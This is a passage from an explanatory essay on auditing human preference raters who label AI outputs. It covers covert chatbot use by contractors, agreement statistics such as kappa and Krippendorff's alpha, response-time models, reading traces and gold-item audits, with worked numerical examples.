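Some raters use AI without permission. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor said colleagues use AI "all the time" and that it is the surest way to be removed from a project. Another admitted using AI and showed 404 Media a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

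Banning AI help can make sense even though it can make labels more accurate, because a company can get a chatbot's verdict without paying a person $50 an hour. Gilardi and colleagues put the cost of a ChatGPT label at less than a third of a cent in 2023. If raters use AI secretly, the company also can't record which suggestions they saw, so it can't work out what the raters added. Some developers allow AI help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, the guideline for human raters covered the use of language models as well as web search.

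The damage from secret copying depends on how many raters do it. In the earlier panel of five, each rater is right 75% of the time and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose some of them secretly copy the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the other raters. The majority is then right 88.6% of the time with one copier, 81.6% with two, and 70% with three. Three copiers always outvote the other two raters, so the panel is only as accurate as the chatbot. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, the copying wouldn't lower the panel's accuracy.

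Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many preference raters copy an AI's answers. In an early study of a different task, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. They based this estimate on keystrokes and a program that classified the text. People often use chatbots to summarise, so the rate could be much lower for picking the better of two replies.

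More recent figures vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. We can infer little from either figure about vetted contractors who could lose well-paid work, but the gap between the platforms is a good reason to distrust any single estimate.

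### Catching AI use

Cox reported that people who review contractors' work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious. They may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because the project's instructions describe them as unreliable, and they may not use AI themselves.

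Researchers who collect written answers rely on similar signs. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 had spotted an AI-like writing style, and the same number had noticed unusually fast work. Only five had used automated detectors.

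Speed may be a poor clue to AI use. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it may reflect the platform more than the AI, since most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk. But a reviewer looking for fast workers would have missed many of the suspected users.

Blocking copy and paste also worked badly. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none with a request not to use it, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

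Most of these signs depend on written text. Project Lily's reviewers can look for them in the critiques that contractors write, but a rater who only clicks on the better reply leaves no text to check. For such cases, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that measures whether a rater agrees with other raters more than a language model's answers would explain.

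Suppose the company runs its own model on every comparison and sets aside 100 in which the model ranks the first reply higher. Ana, a careful rater, prefers the first reply in 80 of them. Ben secretly copies the model's choices, so he picks the first reply in all 100.

1. Compare Ben's verdict with Ana's on the same question. They match 80% of the time.
2. Compare Ben's verdict on one question with Ana's on another question from the 100. They also match 80% of the time.
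3. Subtract the second figure from the first. Ben scores zero, because his verdicts don't depend on anything in the replies that the model's verdict leaves out.

Carla also prefers the first reply in 80 of the 100, but she reads the replies. Her verdicts would match Ana's 68% of the time by chance alone. If they match on 78% of the same questions, she scores 0.10, the difference between the two rates. This score is close to a measure of added information, with the model's verdict as X and Ana's label as a proxy for quality.

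Like any test that relies on other raters, the score can fail if Ben and several colleagues all use a chatbot that the company hasn't thought of. Zhang and colleagues found that separate answers from language models usually remained correlated even after accounting for the company's own sample. In simulations, their method worked well against raters who copy some answers and judge the rest. It may fail against a rater who forms a judgment and then blends it with the chatbot's. Catching that rater may take many questions with known answers.

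Raters can also spoil labels without AI. One contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. In the panel of five, one rater who chose at random would lower the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 84.4%, and one who always voted for the worse reply would lower it to 73.8%. Zhang and colleagues' score would be about zero for the random rater, and −0.10 for the other if that rater reversed Carla's verdicts.

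## What agreement between raters shows

A company that doesn't know the right answers can still check whether its raters agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec's *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the interviewees who managed raters aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, although they knew that raters can agree and still be wrong.

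### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high even if neither rater looks at the items. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of outputs acceptable, and they agree on 82% of outputs. If they had assigned their labels at random at the same rates, we would expect both to say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of outputs and both to say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for the same 82% agreement.

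Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and negative when they agree less often than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the labels among the items. Its maximum is also 1. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing labels. It can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5, as weighted kappa does for pairs of raters.

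Neither measure corrects for a shared rule. Suppose two raters accept every output with an even number of words and reject the rest. If they count correctly, they always agree, and as long as both kinds of output appear, $p_e$ is below 1 and kappa is $(1 - p_e)/(1 - p_e) = 1$. Kappa would also be 1 if they shared an excellent rule. Shared suggestions cause the same problem. In the earlier example of five raters, copying half the time raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.41 while making the majority less accurate.

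A team can also raise agreement by using a cruder measure. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team labelled longer stretches of text because this made agreement easier, but a claim about a woman made three times in one exchange then counted only once. The interviewee thought the repetition mattered because hearing a claim five times has more impact than hearing it once.

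### Agreement in preference data

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found in 2022 that agreement was 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test. If both answers are equally common, 73% agreement gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46. The 63% match between Anthropic's researchers and its raters, also from 2022, would give 0.26.

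More recent figures come from a wide range of tasks. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experts compared finished work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected choices between chatbot replies. Three raters judged 150 pairs for *PADMÉ* (2026). In *MKA* (2026), another test on professional tasks, people decided whether work passed or failed individual criteria.

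| Source | What raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Which reply is better | Alpha 0.25 |
| *PADMÉ* | Which output is better | Alpha 0.35 |
| *MKA* | Whether work meets one criterion | 99.8%, kappa 0.996 |

Raters seem to agree on overall judgements no more often than they did in 2020. They may still have improved, because the comparisons may have become harder. In the 2020 study, researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which were between two outputs of the same model.

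The *MKA* figure is far higher partly because its researchers selected criteria about facts, numbers and structure. Two people can easily agree on whether a spreadsheet contains the right total but may still disagree about whether the whole report is good. Agreement on whether a report meets the criteria also doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

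Raw agreement depends on the number of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an early project in which researchers picked the best of four outputs and agreed about 60% of the time. Chance agreement with four equally popular options is 25%, so kappa is 0.47, almost the same as for 73% agreement on a choice between two.

Kappa can be unstable when a label is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), two people marked news articles for features that might bias a reader. They agreed on 45 of 50 articles about whether the text appealed to the popularity of an opinion, but kappa was only 0.23 because they would be expected to agree on 87% of articles by chance. One had marked three articles and the other four, and the figures imply that only one article was marked by both. The low kappa correctly indicates poor agreement about which articles to mark, but with so few marked,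 changing one label would change kappa a lot.

Other statistics treat rare labels differently. Gwet's AC1, for example, would give the same two people a score of 0.89. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and there is no settled threshold for a good score.

Filtering can change the figures even more, without any rater changing an answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five raters judge each pair of replies, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Weighted kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs with an average label near zero raised it to 0.878.

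Some of this increase is automatic. If five people toss coins to choose between two replies, at least three will pick the same one. A researcher who keeps only those three labels gets perfect agreement, even though nobody read the replies. NVIDIA's finer scale and smaller panels make the effect weaker, and the filtered labels may well be better for training, since an outlier is often a mistake. But 0.878 measures agreement among the labels kept after filtering, not among all the labels the raters gave. The same applies to the 0.890 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *HelpSteer3-Preference* after similar filtering. They also credit strict recruitment and quality control, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

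Raters may also agree because they talked to each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they discussed. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the less confident person may have given in.

### What low agreement can mean

Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes of bad or inconsistent labels. Raters may fail to follow the instructions because they are tired or looking for keywords instead of reading. The instructions may be unclear, or the item may not contain enough information to decide. Raters may have different values. The label may also have come from the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI model when the company wanted a person's preference.

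Retraining raters helps only when they aren't following instructions. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers blamed raters for low agreement and refused to pay many of them. If the instructions were unclear, this is unfair, and the next group of raters will have the same problem.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on chatbot replies, using two datasets that still included disagreements between raters. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of the disputed pairs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

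| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

A user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply had 356 words and the other 53, and careful people could easily prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes.

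That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the replies, without asking the raters. Two replies nearly always differ in length, and careless raters would disagree about such pairs too. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Errors in a reply are a worrying cause of disagreement because some raters may have missed them.

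Patterns in the labels can narrow down the cause of disagreement. In *BAIT*, one person marked 24 articles for dwelling on the negative and the other marked 11. Given those totals, a kappa of 0.47 means that all 11 were among the 24. The two were almost certainly looking for the same thing, but one needed stronger evidence. Careless raters would have overlapped less.

A single unclear instruction can also produce a pattern in disagreements. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three of the authors checked an AI model's labels on 75 items about compliance with regulations. They disagreed with the model on 18 items, and in 12 of these a person said the regulation didn't apply while the model labeled it as applicable and broken. With a rubric, the three largely agreed with one another on the 35 contested items, with kappas between 0.73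 and 0.91. As with the detailed hate-speech guidelines, this agreement doesn't show that their shared reading was right.

Sometimes the different readings reflect different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a shared eight-criterion rubric and practised it together for 90 minutes. On the criterion about boundaries and disclaimers, alpha was −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a two out of five, while another gave threes, fours and fives.

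A large difference in strictness between the psychiatrists is enough to produce a negative alpha, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean they ranked the replies in opposite orders. Their intraclass correlation was slightly positive at 0.087, so their scores rose and fell together a little.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist reported giving high scores only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. A company could still remove most of the disagreement by writing either standard into the rubric. That would raise alpha without showing which standard is better for users.

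The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies involving suicide than about those involving ADHD. A developer who discards the items raters disagree on could therefore lose many of the labels on the subjects where a bad reply does the most harm.

Raters can also interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Clearer instructions would help if that is why raters disagree. If they share a definition but still want different things, a developer might do better to train models that adapt to different users.

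### Estimating accuracy without right answers

When several raters label the same items, a developer can try to estimate each rater's accuracy from the labels alone. The classic method is Dawid–Skene estimation. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces it to 1979, when Dawid and Skene wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It works like this:

1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by taking the majority's answer.
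2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Guess the right labels again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

A developer can sometimes work out how accurate raters are from how often they agree. Suppose Dana is right 90% of the time, Eli 80% and Farid 70%. There are two equally common answers, and the three make their mistakes independently. Dana and Eli agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Dana and Farid agree 66% of the time, and Eli and Farid 62%. If all three do better than chance, no other set of accuracies gives these three rates.

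Suppose that Eli and Farid both secretly copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. They agree with each other on every item, and each agrees with Dana 66% of the time. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it estimates that Eli and Farid are always right and that Dana is right only 66% of the time. These estimates fit the labels perfectly. The developer would then trust Eli and Farid and ignore Dana, the most accurate rater.

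Shared errors have this effect in real data too, though usually a milder one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of nine AI judges whose mistakes were so similar that together they gave about as much information as two independent ones. On one dataset, Dawid–Skene estimation was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority. Human raters may have less in common than AI models do, but a shared rule or suggestion makes their mistakes more alike.

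The method also assumes that each item has one correct label, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes. If two of the psychiatrists had shared a view about disclaimers, the method would have treated the third as inaccurate, even if that psychiatrist had consistently applied a defensible standard.

Even when raters are independent, their labels can have two explanations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, wanted to find attentive users among people choosing between replies from two chatbots. Suppose a user picks the first chatbot's reply 60% of the time. The first chatbot may be better 60% of the time, and the user may be choosing carefully. Or the first chatbot may always be better, and the user may be paying attention a fifth of the time and guessing otherwise. The labels look the same in both cases. Cai and Li solve this by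 having experts label a few dozen comparisons to find out how often the first chatbot is better.

### Comparisons that remain useful

Agreement is more informative when a company compares groups of raters. To test the effect of a suggested answer, the company can show it to a random subset of raters, then measure how often they agree with the other raters on the same items.

The table uses the earlier example, in which raters are right 75% of the time without help and the suggestion is right 70% of the time. It compares copying the suggestion with a different kind of help that makes each rater 82% accurate and keeps their mistakes independent.

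| Effect of the help | Two assisted raters agree | An assisted and an unassisted rater agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Raters copy half the time | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| Raters become more accurate | 70.6% | 66.1% |

Agreement among assisted raters rises equally whether the help makes them more accurate or leads them to repeat the suggestion's mistakes. Their agreement with unassisted raters rises only if the help makes them more accurate, because unassisted raters never saw the suggestion and have no reason to make the same mistakes.

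The test can still mislead if unassisted raters all make the same mistake. If they all overlook dead links that the help points out, assisted raters will agree with them less often but be right more often. The company would then need to check some of the disputed items itself. But if assisted raters agree much more with each other and no more with anyone else, the company shouldn't take their agreement as evidence of better labels.

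It also helps to compare items that a rule decides with items it leaves open. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), on content moderation, observes that when written rules don't settle a case, labels reflect how people resolved the ambiguity. Agreement on these cases can't come from just applying the rule.

Suppose raters must prefer a reply with a citation to one without, and this rule settles 70% of pairs. In the other 30%, both replies have citations or neither does. One team agrees on every pair the rule settles and on half of the rest, for 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.70. Another team sometimes forgets the rule and agrees on 80% of both kinds of pair, for a kappa of 0.60. The first team has the higher overall kappa, but on the pairs the rule doesn't settle, its kappa is zero and the second team's is 0.60. A company that wants raters for their judgement should probably prefer the second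 team.

The open pairs may be harder than the others, so some drop in agreement is normal. Raters may also agree on them for poor reasons. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers who compared legal work had no rubric, and each matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, but they may have favoured longer outputs. The company should therefore also check open pairs whose two replies are about the same length.

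## What timing and reading behaviour show

Raters can agree without having read the replies properly. Almost any labelling website can record how long raters took, and some can also record what they read.

### Minimum times

The simplest check is to set a minimum plausible time for each item and discard any rating made faster than that. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of people's ratings of images and video clips, the researchers did the task themselves to set minimums of 10 seconds for an image and 30 for a clip. They discarded 3,254 ratings that were too fast and flagged any rater who was too fast more than 20% of the time.

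A time cut-off is easier to defend when response times fall into two clusters. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), 597 people answered five questions each, and some had clearly rushed. The researchers set the cut-off at 33 seconds for all five questions and dropped the 93 people who finished faster, averaging less than seven seconds per question.

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute, roughly double a typical adult's, and leaves no time for scoring. The researchers kept the fastest rater, an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady. Dropping this person also changed the results about as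 much as dropping some of the slower raters. The steady pace is weak evidence of careful reading, since someone clicking at random could keep one too, but the rater's job makes the speed more believable.

A minimum time is also easy to get around. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed 207 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% said they spent the extra time on other things. The survey also found that 22.4% said they had had work unfairly rejected for being too fast. The researchers advise against rejecting work because of its timing unless the speed is humanly impossible.

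The timing check catches people who can't have read the item, but it misses those who wait before clicking and those who read everything and then copy a suggestion. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4's suggested labels, the assisted raters were no faster than the others.

### Why close choices take longer

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing two replies gathers noisy evidence a little at a time. The running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the reply the person prefers. The person picks one reply if the total reaches +a first and the other if it reaches −a first.

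The drift v is the strength of the preference, and the threshold a is how much evidence the person wants before deciding. With one unit of noise, the formulas that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* are

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

"Correct" here means picking the reply that the drift favours. The time excludes reading, and its units are arbitrary.

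| Strength of preference (v) | Threshold (a) | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

The rater is equally cautious in the first three rows, and closer choices take longer. In the fourth, a hastier rater faces a harder choice than in the third but takes the same time. A developer who saw only the time couldn't tell whether the choice was easy or the rater was hasty.

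The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a reward gap of 2av. Decision times are most useful when raters nearly all agree. If a is 1, raters pick the favoured reply 98.2% of the time when the preference strength v is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3. By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 330 labels per pair to tell those two strengths apart, but only about 25 decision times, because the mean time falls from 0.48 to 0.33.

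In the model, choice and response time are independent when v and a are fixed, so quick answers on a given pair are right as often as slow ones. The model therefore gives no reason to discard the fastest labels on that pair.

### Learning preferences from response times

Several groups have used these formulas to get more information from each label. Li and colleagues fitted the model to people in three existing datasets, then simulated an algorithm that had limited time with each person to find their favourite option. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices. Decision times helped most with strong preferences and added little for weak ones.

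In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) trained reward models on comparisons of AI-generated images, using the drift-diffusion model to simulate both choices and response times. Training on both gave substantially smaller errors than training on choices alone. Because the data were simulated, the test couldn't show whether real raters behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

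Response times might also help when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters moderately prefer reply A (v = 1), 40% strongly prefer reply B (v = 3), and a is 1 for everyone. About 53% of the labels will favour A, even though the average preference is for B. The response times show the difference in strength, because B's supporters take less than half as long to decide on average.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater gives only one label, which choices alone can't do. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a related theoretical result about adapting a model to new types of rater.

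Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated preferences matched that of the average person's, with 1 being a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them, which correspond to errors of about 4 degrees and 6 to 7 degrees. Response times improved the estimates, though choices alone already gave good ones.

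The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold a. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary, and this could be a serious problem with preference labels. Because the method treats a quick choice as a strong preference, a rater who glances at both replies and picks the one with a citation would count for more than a colleague who checks whether the citation is real.

### When a procedure hides the closeness of a choice

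*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, which avoids comparing fast raters with slow ones. It then trains the reward model to predict bigger reward gaps between the two responses when the rater chose faster. In simulations, this method needed only 61–83% as much data to match training on choices alone.

Response times didn't help gauge the strength of preferences in the MultiPref dataset, which 227 crowd workers had labelled. Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a much better guide, and using it raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

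Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure may have hidden the link between how long raters took and how strong their preferences were. Besides choosing a reply, raters had to record the strength of their preference, compare the replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their answers, all of which added to the recorded time. The researchers haven't tested this explanation by removing the extra steps, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible.

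Suppose a rater takes 5 seconds on average to decide a clear pair and 10 seconds to decide a close one, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds for each. If the times are normally distributed, a close pair will take longer than a clear one about 88% of the time. If the rater must also fill in a form for each pair, which takes 90 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the close pair will take longer only about 57% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance.

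The time spent filling in a form makes it harder to infer from the total time how close a choice was, because form time varies for unrelated reasons, such as how much the rater wrote. If the form always took exactly 90 seconds, a developer could subtract them. Reading time causes the same problem, since a long reply takes longer to read even if it is obviously bad. Recording a separate time for each step might recover some of the link between time and the closeness of the choice, provided that raters don't make up their minds while they are still reading.

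A strict rule can also stop decision times from reflecting how close two replies are in quality. If raters must prefer a reply with a citation, they can decide in seconds between two replies that are almost equally good. Their times then depend on how quickly they can spot a citation.

### What raters actually read

Total time doesn't show what a rater was doing. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, researchers recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. The website blurred the text, so people had to move the mouse over words to read them.

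In 54% of trials, people returned to a section they had already read. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. They also skipped more of the rejected reply, mostly towards the end. Skipping may be a sensible way to save time if a reply is bad from the start, but a rater who stops halfway can't notice a good correction or a dangerous mistake in the last paragraph.

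Raters who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed switched between the two replies more. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, which adds about six seconds for two replies of average length. The share of words people read was not significantly related to agreement.

The researchers didn't control how anyone read, so these correlations don't show that raters should re-read more or take less time. A close pair could make people read slowly, switch between the replies and disagree, as the drift-diffusion model would predict. In that case, hurrying them wouldn't make the pair any clearer. Re-reading might improve people's judgement, but careful people might also re-read more and agree more for other reasons. Or people might mostly re-read when they already have a clear favourite and want to confirm it. To test whether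 re-reading helps, researchers could ask a random half of raters to re-read both replies before choosing.

The statistical tests also treated pairs of raters as independent, although the same person appears in several pairs, so the results are probably less certain than they look. Reading blurred text with a mouse is unnatural, and some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down.

Still, a reading record can show how much of the text someone read, which total time can't. The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than 10% of the words. Someone who left a page open without reading it would pass a minimum-time check but fail this one.

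### Time limits

Many raters also have a maximum time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity and the union AWU-CWA, is based on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA's members work for Google's parent company and its contractors. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group felt this time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week.

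Some workers said they weren't paid for time they spent past a task's limit. One described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Another had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback, and said that on some projects a task expired without pay if it ran past the maximum time.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited survey respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. The survey also covers many jobs besides preference rating and doesn't measure accuracy. But if raters often skip long tasks, a developer will get fewer labels on long replies, and those labels may come from the raters most willing to skim.

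In the drift-diffusion model, a time limit might make raters lower their decision threshold, a. If the drift rate, v, is 1, halving a from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 and accuracy from 88% to 73%. Three of these hasty raters would together use slightly less decision time than one careful rater, but their majority would be right only 82% of the time. All three would also have to read the replies, which would probably cancel the time saved.

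No experiment seems to have randomly varied the time allowed for preference labels. The closest evidence comes from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice test on long passages. In one part of the project, people could read the question for as long as they liked but then had only 45 seconds with the passage. They answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search for answers.

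Searching works well when the answer is in one sentence, but it would work less well for deciding whether a whole essay makes sense. Raters under a tight time limit might therefore get better at finding a banned phrase without getting better at judging the reply.

Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it, either, as the failure of forced delays in visual search suggests.

### One rater and a whole group

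The time a rater spends on a single label can be short enough to show that they didn't read the replies, but it can't show that they did. A rater who labels two short replies in ten seconds may have found the choice obvious, read quickly or followed a rule.

With hundreds of labels from one rater, a company can compare pairs of similar length and check whether that person slows down on the ones other raters disagree on. Someone who takes the same time on every pair may not be weighing the replies. But filling in a long form could also produce this pattern, so it justifies reviewing the person's work but not withholding their pay.

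Group averages are more precise but can hide a minority. In one experiment in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people took an average of 15.0 seconds to respond in simple dialogues and 27.6 seconds in complex ones. The researchers argued that the difference would have been smaller if people had used a chatbot to answer, so the times suggested genuine effort. This is reasonable evidence about most participants. But if one in five had used a chatbot and taken 15 seconds every time, the others would have needed to average only about 31 seconds on the complex dialogues to bring the overall average to 27.6.

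A company could learn more by recording how long raters take in the earlier test, where only a random subset of them see a suggested answer. If those raters no longer slow down on close pairs, the suggestion has probably changed how they decide. They may have stopped weighing the replies, or the suggestion may have helped them notice something that made the choice easier. Either would shorten their times, so the company would need some items with known answers to tell which had happened.

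## Audits with known, repeated and altered items

Timing can suggest that a rater has stopped weighing the replies, but a company needs items it controls to confirm this. It can include comparisons with known answers, repeat earlier comparisons, or add a fault to a reply and check which raters notice.

### Gold items

Gold items, whose answers the company fixes beforehand, are a standard check in paid online labelling. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that their number should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, so someone who labels 400 comparisons would get 20. If the pass mark is 15, about 98% of raters who guess every time would fail, compared with about 1% of raters who are right 90% of the time.

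Pairs with a correct answer are hard to find in preference data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and must look like the rest of the work. They run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its prediction is furthest from 50%. Experts can then check these pairs. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

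A test with 90 raters compared gold items with plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold item right matched the dataset's labels on the ordinary pairs more often than raters who missed one, and this gap was wider than the corresponding gap for the instructions. The difference is unsurprising because gold items also test agreement with the dataset's labels, while an instruction tests only whether someone is reading.

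Choosing gold items by a reward model's confidence also selects the easiest pairs, and that confidence may be high for a bad reason. If the model has learned to score long replies higher, a rater who always picks the longer reply will pass the audit easily.

A gold item tests whether the rater knows the official answer. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer a reply with a citation, and the company's staff set the gold answers by following those guidelines. A rater who only looks for citations gets every gold item right. A more careful rater opens a citation, finds that it doesn't support the claim, picks the other reply and fails the item. If raters' jobs depend on these items, the careful one will soon stop opening citations.

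This is fine if the company wants to know whether raters follow the guidelines. To test their judgement, it needs gold items on which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as a pair where the reply with a citation is false and the one without is true. Someone who hasn't seen the guidelines should set the answers. Drawing gold items at random would work badly even if all the answers were correct. In the earlier examples, the citation rule was right 70% of the time and a rater using judgement 75% of the time, a difference too small to detect with 20 items.

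Raters can also learn to recognise gold items. If the pool is small, the same items keep coming back and workers flag them to one another. Cai and Li point out that a company can't use gold items when its raters are ordinary chatbot users comparing answers to their own questions, because it doesn't control what they ask.

### Repeat items

Repeat items don't need a correct answer, because the company only checks whether a rater's two verdicts match.

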